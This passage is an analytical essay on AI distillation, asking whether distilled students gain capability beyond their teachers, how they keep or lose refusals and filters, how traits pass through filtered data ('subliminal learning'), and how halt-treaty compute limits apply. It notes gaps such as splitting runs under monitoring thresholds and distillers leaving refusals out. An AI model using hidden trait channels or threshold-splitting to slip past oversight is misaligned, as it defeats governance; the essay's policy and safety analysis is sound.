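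Bay and Yearick's formula can only illustrate the difference, because it assumes a particular statistical spread of difficulty. With an average success rate of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, a student that has failed once has a 10 per cent chance on its next attempt, and one that has failed 19 times has a 1 per cent chance. Twenty attempts then succeed on about 53 per cent of tasks, which is worse than the teacher does with a single attempt at the same price. With a correlation of 0.4, they succeed on about 61 per cent, the same as the teacher.

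A faulty checker reduces the gain further. If a checker passes a fraction T of correct answers and a fraction F of wrong ones, the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) puts a ceiling on accuracy of

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

where p is the model's success rate per attempt. For the student in the example, with a checker that never rejects a correct answer, the ceiling is 71 per cent if the checker passes a tenth of wrong answers and 56 per cent if it passes a fifth. Once it passes more than a sixth, no number of attempts will bring the student up to the teacher's 60 per cent. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in tests of real models on programming tasks. Weaker models more often wrote faulty programs that still passed the standard tests, and some could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o on any budget.

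When no checker exists, a user can take the most common answer from many attempts. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME in single attempts and 83.3 per cent when voting across 64 attempts, above R1's single-attempt score of 79.8 per cent. That lead is about one problem in 30, and R1 rose to 86.7 per cent with voting. Using 64 long attempts may not save money either. Erol and colleagues found that voting rarely improved results enough to justify its cost.

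Premise 1, that a compressed student can do nothing its teacher could not already do, therefore needs to specify a budget. With one attempt each, the student in the example is worse than its teacher, and with unlimited attempts the teacher succeeds too, so the premise holds in both cases. With $1 each, the student can reliably complete a task that its teacher cannot, so the premise is false. A defender of the exemption can reply that this only shows that distillation moves the cost frontier, which the argument already concedes.

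The reply works as long as somebody could have paid for the teacher's attempts. But suppose a teacher solves a problem once in 10 million attempts at $1 each, while its student solves it once in 20 million at a tenth of a cent each. The expected cost of a solution falls from $10 million to $20,000. The teacher could have solved the problem in principle, but the student may be the first model anyone uses to solve it.

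### Shrunken copies and improved small models

DistilBERT is the clearest case of transfer, because nothing in its training came from a more capable source than BERT, and the gain was in speed and size. But its slightly lower average score does not prove it passed the strict test on every task.

Alpaca and the R1 students were existing models that distillation made much more useful. That is growth if the baseline is the student before distillation, but it looks more like transfer when the students are compared with their teachers. The largest R1 student, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored below R1 in mathematics, science questions and programming. The small blind comparison of Alpaca with its teacher doesn't provide enough evidence to judge them task by task.

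The smallest R1 student shows that distillation may move the cost frontier for some tasks and not others. It has only 1.5 billion parameters, yet it scored 28.9 per cent on the AIME, ahead of GPT-4o at 9.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0. On graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8 per cent, well behind their 49.9 and 65.0. It performed well in competition mathematics for its low cost, but R1 could already solve such problems more often.

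### Several teachers

A student with several teachers is harder to classify. Developers now use this kind of distillation to merge specialist models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separately training twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each for skills such as mathematics, coding and search, then distilling their abilities into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same step with seven specialists. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the specialists all start from one model, and the student is the same size as each of them. The stated aim is to retain every specialist's capability, so the student is not a compressed version of any single teacher.

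It is fairer to compare such a student with whichever teacher is best at each task, because comparing it with only one of its teachers would make almost any result look like growth. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), three specialist models with 1.5 billion parameters each taught a student of the same size, and the student beat the best of the three on five of nine benchmarks in logic, programming and mathematics. On a combined scale where 1 stands for the best teacher on each benchmark, the student scored 1.05. A more standard method of learning from several teachers reached only 0.90, so a student can surpass its best teachers, but learning from several does not guarantee it.

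Image generators show a similar mixture. In *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), a student model trained on four specialist models beat the original, slower model on all six reported measures, but some specialists still beat it on several of the measures they had trained for.

A student might also combine skills that no single teacher had together. For example, one specialist may be good at finding scientific papers and another at writing analysis software, but if neither can do a task that needs both skills, sending it to the better specialist won't help. Merging several teachers may therefore extend the capability frontier, so it should not count as transfer without evidence that the student stays within that frontier.

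### The best of many slow attempts

Training a student only on the teacher's correct attempts, as DeepSeek did for mathematics and programming, could make the student more reliable than the teacher. If the teacher solves a problem once in 20 attempts, the student may learn to solve it nearly every time. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems in a typical single attempt, but 90.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts, so its students had some room to become more reliable than it was. On average, they did not.

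Whether success would count as transfer or growth depends on the definition. Every worked answer came from the teacher, so the student has learned only what the teacher could sometimes produce. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that can no longer do a task from one that still does it on some attempts. By that distinction, the student would gain reliability rather than a new ability. Under the strict test, this still counts as growth, because the student reliably completes tasks that the teacher completes only sometimes.

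A good reason to prefer the strict answer is that a developer can use the improved student as the next teacher and repeat the process. The new teacher may sometimes solve problems that were previously out of reach. In each round, the checker separates right answers from wrong ones, which the teacher could not do reliably by itself. This process is close to the feedback loop that the restrictions are meant to prevent. Errors in the checker limit how far it can go because, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, they put wrong answers into the training data. The limit is weaker for problems with exact checks, such as formal proofs.

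Distilling a slow teacher doesn't necessarily lead to any of this. If the teacher reliably solves a problem after an hour of reasoning and the student learns to solve it in a minute, the only change is that solving it takes less time and computing power.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Further training can remove any limit on the student that comes from the teacher. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a version of the 32-billion-parameter R1 student that other developers trained further with reinforcement learning. Its AIME score rose from 72.6 to 79.7 per cent, almost the same as R1's. The score of a 7-billion-parameter student rose from 55.5 to 69.8, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one from 28.9 to 43.1.

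Some gains of this kind have not held up. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports new tests of several versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter student. Most versions showed no meaningful improvement after reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, the version that scored 43.1, was the exception, with significant gains across benchmarks.

None of these students clearly surpassed R1, so they may still have passed the strict test. But their later gains were not transfer from R1. The reward came from checking answers, and R1's abilities did not limit what the students could learn from that training. The distillation stage of such a model might count as transfer, but the finished model should not.

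### A student as large as its teacher

Distillation can count as compression even when the student is the same size as the teacher. In the LMSYS experiment, a model that served as its own teacher came to reason in fewer tokens, so the cost per task fell although the number of parameters did not. If the student gained no new tasks it could do reliably, this was transfer in the same sense as DistilBERT.

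The equal-sized student in *Latent-MOPD* is different because it surpassed its best teacher on some benchmarks. Parameter counts would not distinguish the two cases and would make a small student trained with extensive reinforcement learning look safer than either.

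## How much of the teacher's skill and safety training a student keeps

Premise 1 of the argument for an exemption is that a compressed student can do nothing its teacher could not. In most published comparisons, the student scores lower than its teacher, by anywhere from a few points to most of the teacher's score. Safety is harder to predict because a student can learn some of its teacher's safeguards from the teacher's outputs, but others are not part of the model.

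### Early imitators of ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers believed that they could match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its answers. Alpaca's makers had judged it about equal to its teacher in a small blind comparison, and the developers of Vicuna, a similar model, claimed 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief by fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens, much of it conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 per cent of them as equal or better.

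Broad imitation of ChatGPT, however, did not improve the models' scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall or programming, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81 per cent of the time. That is almost the same as the 83 per cent agreement between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example the imitator explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's usual format, an overview followed by a list, but got the substance completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist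 knowledge could easily miss such errors, which is a good reason to distrust blind comparisons like Alpaca's.

Training on narrower data worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same models only on those. The larger LLaMA model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT, and the smaller one's rose from 17 to 22. Evidently, a student could learn a particular skill from its teacher's text when the text covered that skill well.

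The researchers thought this happened because a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and light fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to draw on that knowledge. The imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding more ChatGPT answers. They also said that an imitator's capabilities are roughly limited by those of the model it copies, which is close to premise 1. But these were small models trained on ordinary chat, and the researchers warned that better ways of collecting data might change the result.

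### The R1 students beside their teacher

DeepSeek's students trained on 4.3 billion tokens of text, nearly 30 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. Most of DeepSeek's text was worked reasoning that ended in a checked answer. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. The first four columns give the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, and the last is a rating from the programming-contest site Codeforces, where higher is better.

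| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
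| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |

No student reached R1's score on any of the five tests, and how much each lost depended heavily on the test's difficulty. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier mathematics problems, but only 36 per cent on the AIME and 26 per cent on LiveCodeBench. An evaluator who used only MATH-500 would overestimate how much of R1's skill the model had kept.

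The science scores also overstate the small students' skill, because the questions are multiple choice with four options and blind guessing earns about 25 per cent. The smallest student scored about 9 points above chance, while R1 scored more than 46 points above it.

Size does not explain all of the differences. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on the AIME and on Codeforces, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the slightly larger Llama student in mathematics. All four trained on the same examples, so the Qwen students probably did better because their base models were already better at mathematics. This fits the earlier finding about base models.

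The training set was mainly mathematics and programming, so the science questions are a modest test of how well skills carry over to other subjects. The 32-billion-parameter student kept 91 per cent of R1's score on the AIME and 87 per cent on science, or about 80 per cent on science after subtracting what guessing would earn. That loss is far smaller than the drop the ChatGPT imitators showed outside their training data. The comparison is narrow, because all five tests have answers that software can check. It doesn't measure how well the students write, recall obscure facts or carry out long tasks with tools.

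DeepSeek compared the distilled student with a model trained by reinforcement learning from the same 32-billion-parameter base, which helps to show how much the student gained from its teacher beyond what it might have learned without one. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The distilled student had a large lead on the AIME and also finished 17.0 points ahead on LiveCodeBench, 7.1 on the science questions and 2.7 on MATH-500. With voting across 64 attempts, it still led on the AIME, 83.3 to 60.0.

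Small models can learn some reasoning skill without a teacher. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first reasoning model existed, so its pre-training could not have included any reasoning model's output. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored 55.5 per cent, but it started from a newer Qwen model.

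DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. This is a developer's judgement, not an experimental result, though it agrees with premise 1.

### What a model can solve in many attempts

A model's single-attempt score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or only because it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these cases using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is the ordinary score when k = 1, and when k is in the hundreds it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

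Researchers compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt in every comparison. When the models had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, however, the original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 per cent with 128 attempts. In one training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

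A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics. The original model had answered 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing almost never produces a program that passes every test. One of the programming models was DeepCoder-14B, which other developers made by applying reinforcement learning to an R1 student. On this evidence, reinforcement learning after distillation makes a student more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

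By contrast, the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 student solved more problems than the Qwen model it started from, however many attempts the two had. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that the student did not have. They tested only one distilled model and compared it with its starting point and two other Qwen variants. They did not compare it with R1, so their results don't show whether the student could solve anything that R1 could not.

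*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) offers another explanation for the wider range. It compares a base model with two distilled versions. One is a public DeepSeek student, trained on about 800,000 of R1's responses. The other learned only from a teacher's answers to questions the base model could already sometimes answer correctly, which gave it the teacher's style of reasoning but little new knowledge. The study attributes the public student's wider range to new knowledge rather than new ways of reasoning. If that is right, a student's gains depend largely on which facts and methods appear in the teacher's text.

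By mid-2026, researchers had not settled whether reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which longer and more carefully controlled training did so. It also cites studies that found more benefit from reinforcement learning when they scored the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues had themselves left open whether models trained in larger runs would eventually surpass the base model.

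### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that the best teacher does not always make the best student. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of text. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy on ordinary text. Cross-entropy is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better.

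A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. In simplified form, the one for distillation is

L_S = L_T + g · h,

where L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. The factor h shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more training text. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is for this student to imitate. It depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training, and it grows as the teacher improves.

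A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. For example, with invented numbers for one small student, a weak teacher with a loss of 2.8 might add a penalty of 0.05, for a total of 2.85. A good teacher with a loss of 2.5 and a penalty of 0.15 gives 2.65. An excellent teacher with a loss of 2.2 might add a penalty of 0.5, leaving the student at 2.70, worse than with the good teacher.

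Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improved, the student's probabilities diverged further from the teacher's, until the student could no longer benefit from the improvement, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. They trace the gap to the student's capacity to learn, meaning both the functions it can represent and how well training can find them. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can have the same effect as a larger one trained briefly.

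An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), reports a simpler rule. In its experiments with two families of small models, the best teacher was about two and a half times the size of its student. Busbridge and colleagues treat a fixed ratio like this as a special case, which holds when developers divide computing power most efficiently between a teacher's size and its training text. DeepSeek gave all six R1 students the same examples, so its results do not show whether a weaker teacher would have suited the smallest student better.

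The capacity gap favours premise 1 because it means that a small student cannot simply absorb whatever a frontier model knows. They also found that, with enough text or computing power, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation for a student of a given size, which favours premise 1 too. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Distillation is therefore a quicker way for a small model to reach a level it could have reached without a teacher.

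The law predicts losses to within about 1 per cent, but it covers only text prediction during pre-training. A low loss on ordinary text does not guarantee success at difficult mathematics, so R1's results can't be inferred from this equation. Some of the students also ended with a lower loss than their teachers, so the teacher's loss is not a hard limit. The student in *Latent-MOPD* similarly came out ahead on some benchmarks.

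### Refusals

A student can learn trained refusals from the teacher's outputs in the same way that it learns anything else, provided the outputs include some.

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up some of its safety behavior. Gudibande and colleagues prompted them with the openings of texts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and found their output less toxic than that of the original LLaMA models. The imitators had learned to decline much as ChatGPT did, though they learned almost none of its factual knowledge. Refusing is partly a matter of style, and this kind of training passed on style most easily.

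The R1 students learned under less favourable conditions. DeepSeek trained a separate model to recognise unsafe answers, using 106,000 prompts with labelled responses, and used its ratings as a reward in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, preference-based rewards were used only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. If the students' reasoning examples came from the unfinished R1, as DeepSeek's more detailed account states, those examples could not have passed on what the later safety training added. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. They may have learned some refusals from the general examples in their training set and kept others from the models they started as.

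A student may also lose some of the refusals it had before distillation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested R1 and models distilled from it, and found that the distilled models were less safe than the safety-trained models they had started from. Fine-tuning on reasoning had apparently weakened the existing refusals, though nobody intended it to.

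Whether a student keeps its teacher's refusals therefore depends on the distiller's choices, which mathematics and programming benchmarks do not measure. A company that compresses its own model can include examples of refusal and test the result. Someone who copies a rival's model for its programming skill may never send it a request it would refuse, so the student would have no refusals to learn from. A distiller who does not want the refusals can also leave them out. Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards is plausible for this reason, but it concerns how certain people distil, and distillation can transmit refusals quite well.

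### Filters and account checks

Distillation does not copy safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters. DeepSeek's tests of R1 give an idea of how much these can contribute. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions for each of 28 kinds of harm, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120, and used a version of GPT-4o to judge the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the questions by itself and to 8.5 per cent with DeepSeek's filter in place.

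The filter first compares each user's message with a list of keywords to flag possible problems. It then sends flagged conversations to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety standards, and the service withdraws the answer if V3 classifies it as breaking them. The filter removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers but raised the overall refusal rate from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent.

The difference was larger still on HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, where R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 alone and 89.3 with the filter. DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to requests for copyrighted material, such as the lyrics of a well-known song. R1 did better on violence, discrimination and privacy.

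A student can learn to imitate answers that passed through a filter, but distillation doesn't copy the filter itself, because it is not in the teacher's parameters. Distillation also doesn't copy identity checks, usage limits, monitoring or the power to close an account, which act on the customer rather than on the model. If the company that owns the teacher also runs the student on its own servers, it can apply the same protections to both, but if it publishes the student's parameters, each user decides whether to add any. DeepSeek recommends that other developers who offer R1 as a service build a similar system, but it cannot make them do so.

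This complicates premise 1. A teacher that refuses a request does not complete the task, which affects the strict test for transfer. If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, a student that no longer refuses will appear to have overtaken its teacher on harmful tasks without learning anything new. To measure whether capability grew, an evaluator should instead estimate what each model could do with its refusals removed. Premise 1 holds on that measure. But members of the public could use the teacher only through a guarded service, so the unguarded student does let them do something they couldn't do before.

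### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the student learned things that a careful reader could find in the training text. But Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even when the text used for distillation is unbiased. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme version of this effect.

"Subliminal Learning: Language Models Transmit Behavioral Traits via Hidden Signals in Data" describes an experiment in which a teacher model, instructed to love owls, wrote sequences of numbers. Any output that contained anything else was discarded, and a fresh copy of the original model, the student, was fine-tuned on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that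 earlier fine-tuning had made broadly malicious, and some of that behaviour appeared in students trained only on its filtered numbers.

The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When the researchers trained one kind of model on numbers from another, the trait generally did not transfer.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let Δ_T be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input at all, the teacher's output now differs from the original by about J·Δ_T, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by Δ_S = η·Jᵀ·J·Δ_T, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

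Δ_T · Δ_S = η·‖J·Δ_T‖²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all. If the two models start from different parameters, Δ_T has no particular meaning for the student and the argument fails.

This route probably did not affect the R1 students, since their bases came from Alibaba and Meta and their teacher's came from DeepSeek. Removing suspicious text from the training set is therefore a more reasonable precaution for them than for a company that distils a model into another copy of the same base. A student with fewer parameters than its teacher cannot start from exactly the same ones, but it can start from some of them, as DistilBERT did with half of its teacher's layers. It is unclear whether such partial sharing is enough for this route to work.

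### Removing knowledge before distilling

Shared parameters also matter for a possible safety benefit of distillation. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, a process called unlearning. Current methods mostly suppress the ability without erasing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the model after unlearning can make the removal much harder to undo.

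The researchers began with an idealised case, training a small language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English alone. To make the bilingual model behave as if it had never been trained on Korean, they distilled the English-only model into it until the two gave almost identical outputs. They also distilled the English-only model into a new network with random parameters. All three models now appeared equally unable to handle Korean.

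The researchers then fine-tuned each one on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly. The student with random starting parameters learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the unwanted skill was multiplication and division, gave the same result. The two students had behaved identically before this fine-tuning, but their different starting parameters had left them with very different abilities.

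In practice, developers have no teacher that never saw the dangerous material, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the skill, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised network. These students also resisted relearning far better than models that had only undergone unlearning. The results depended on how thoroughly the teacher had lost the skill. In arithmetic, after the best method, the teacher could still solve 1.3 per cent of the unwanted problems and 80 per cent of the others. After a weaker method, the teacher could solve 6.8 per cent and 62 per cent, and its student was less resistant to relearning. This is consistent with the experiment by Hinton and colleagues in which a student learned to recognise the digit 3 without seeing any examples of it in training.

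Training a student from random parameters is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model partially and repairing it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

θ' = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where θ stands for the suppressed model's parameters and N for random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original to discard. A higher α made the removal more durable and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pre-training data.

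The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested it with questions that stand in for knowledge useful in biological and cyber attacks. The removed knowledge was harder to restore, but the model also scored 4.88 per cent lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled on too little text, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in the original pre-training.

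A company that already distils its small models from scratch could first remove dangerous knowledge from the teacher at little extra cost. But the R1 students started from pre-trained base models, so they could have kept any dangerous knowledge those models had learned, even if DeepSeek had removed it completely from the teacher.

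## What proposals to halt AI development would do with distillation

Premise 2 of the argument for an exemption is that the restrictions aim to stop AI capability from growing beyond its current level. Halt proposals rarely mention distillation, so testing this premise requires applying their definitions and limits to distillation and examining their drafters' reasons.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed proposal. It is a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the size of AI training runs, monitors AI chips and restricts some research.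 A technical body would administer the rules. Neither the draft nor its commentary mentions distillation.

### Where a student falls under the MIRI draft

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and its examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The source of the training data makes no difference. Distillation is therefore a training run like any other, and the rules depend on its size:

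- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and face no oversight.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, they must report the run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft prohibits post-training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it prohibits all training.

"Post-training" here includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, which is broader than the usual meaning. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

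The 10^23 limit applies to a student that starts as an existing model, as the R1 students did, and the 10^24 limit applies to one that starts from random parameters. It is unclear which limit applies to a student like DistilBERT, which started with some of its teacher's layers, because the draft doesn't say whether such a student is a new model or a modified old one.

Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. The draft does not list any techniques, so the legality of medium-sized distillation would depend on which ones the body chose. The body could also authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Some exceptions could allow runs above 10^24 FLOP, and either the United States or China could veto them. A company that wanted to compress a large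 general-purpose model could ask for an exception, but making a model cheaper is not among the named grounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets out MIRI's position, and its website has another version of the treaty. Article IV of that version has the same limits as the paper's but no whitelist, and it lets a developer go ahead if the supervising agency does not respond within 30 days. A medium-sized distillation run would therefore be legal by default under the website's version, but would need two signatures and an approved technique under the paper's.

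### How much computation distillation takes

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

DeepSeek trained its R1 students on about 800,000 examples. If each is 5,000 tokens long, slightly less than the real average, they come to 4 billion tokens. For a student with 7 billion parameters, one pass through them takes

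6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about a sixtieth of the amount at which monitoring begins. DeepSeek trained on its examples two or three times, but even three passes through all 4.3 billion tokens would put its largest student model, with 70 billion parameters, at about half the monitoring threshold.

| Student | Training text | FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
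| 7 billion parameters, already pre-trained | 4 billion tokens, once | 1.7 × 10^20 | No oversight |
| 32 billion, already pre-trained | 4 billion tokens, once | 7.7 × 10^20 | No oversight |
| 70 billion, already pre-trained | 4.3 billion tokens, three times | 5.4 × 10^21 | No oversight |
| 7 billion, from random parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^23 | Inspectors must approve |
| 70 billion, from random parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

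The developers of the smaller students would not need a monitored data centre either. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s (powerful Nvidia chips) outside monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations under favourable conditions. At that speed, a single pass would take about three hours for the 7-billion-parameter student and a little over 13 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

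The draft would prohibit training a large student from random parameters unless the technical body made an exception. With 15 trillion tokens of text, the largest student that stays within the 10^24 limit has about 11 billion parameters. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distilling a model into a randomly initialised network could make the removal of a dangerous skill much harder to undo, so the prohibition would also block this safety technique for large models. Yet the draft would not monitor the low-compute fine-tuning on reasoning that left some R1 students less safe than the models they started from.

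The small runs take little compute because the base model has already been trained. If pre-training a 70-billion-parameter base took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, distilling R1's reasoning into it added less than a thousandth of that. Once the agreement took effect, nobody could legally train another base model like this without an exception, so distillers would have to use existing ones.

This weakens one of the draft's reasons for ignoring small runs. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP partly because models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless. But those models had little training in total, so they provide little evidence about a model that has had hundreds of times more pre-training and then receives 10^22 FLOP of distillation from a stronger teacher.

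The draft also does not say whether successive runs on the same student are counted together. A developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10^22, without any of them reaching the monitoring threshold. The technical body might treat them as one run, but it would first have to discover them.

### Whether to count the teacher's computation

The MIRI draft counts only the operations in the run that changes the student's parameters. It does not count the operations the teacher performed while writing the examples, because writing text does not optimise anything. It also does not count the teacher's own training.

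The rule is less clear when the teacher takes part in the student's training, as in on-policy distillation. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters scores every token that a 7-billion-parameter student trains on. Scoring takes about 2 × 70 = 140 billion operations per token, and training the student takes about 6 × 7 = 42 billion. If only the student's operations count, the developer can use about 240 billion tokens before reaching the monitoring threshold. If the teacher's scoring also counts, as part of the process that optimises the student, the limit falls to about 55 billion tokens.

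*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its appendixes define a model's training compute as all the computation that could have affected the finished model, including the computation used to prepare the data and, if another AI produced the data, to train that AI. For a distilled model, the total explicitly includes the training of both the student and the larger teacher.

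Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If training the base model of a 70-billion-parameter student took another 6.3 × 10^24, the student's total under Aguirre's rule is slightly over 10^25 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times the compute used in the distillation run alone. That total is about a hundredth of his proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it exceeds the 10^25 FLOP at which American companies would have to register a training run in his example of how the policy could work. The same accounting would make every R1 student illegal under the MIRI draft's limit, because training R1 alone took four times the permitted compute.

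There is a good argument for counting the teacher's computation. Both proposals limit computation because it is a rough guide to capability, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability directly if anyone could predict it before training. When a distillation run uses little computation, that figure is a poor guide to what the student can do, because much of its skill comes from computation somebody else has already done. Counting the teacher's computation also prevents a developer from passing skills from one model to the next through a series of small runs that each look harmless.

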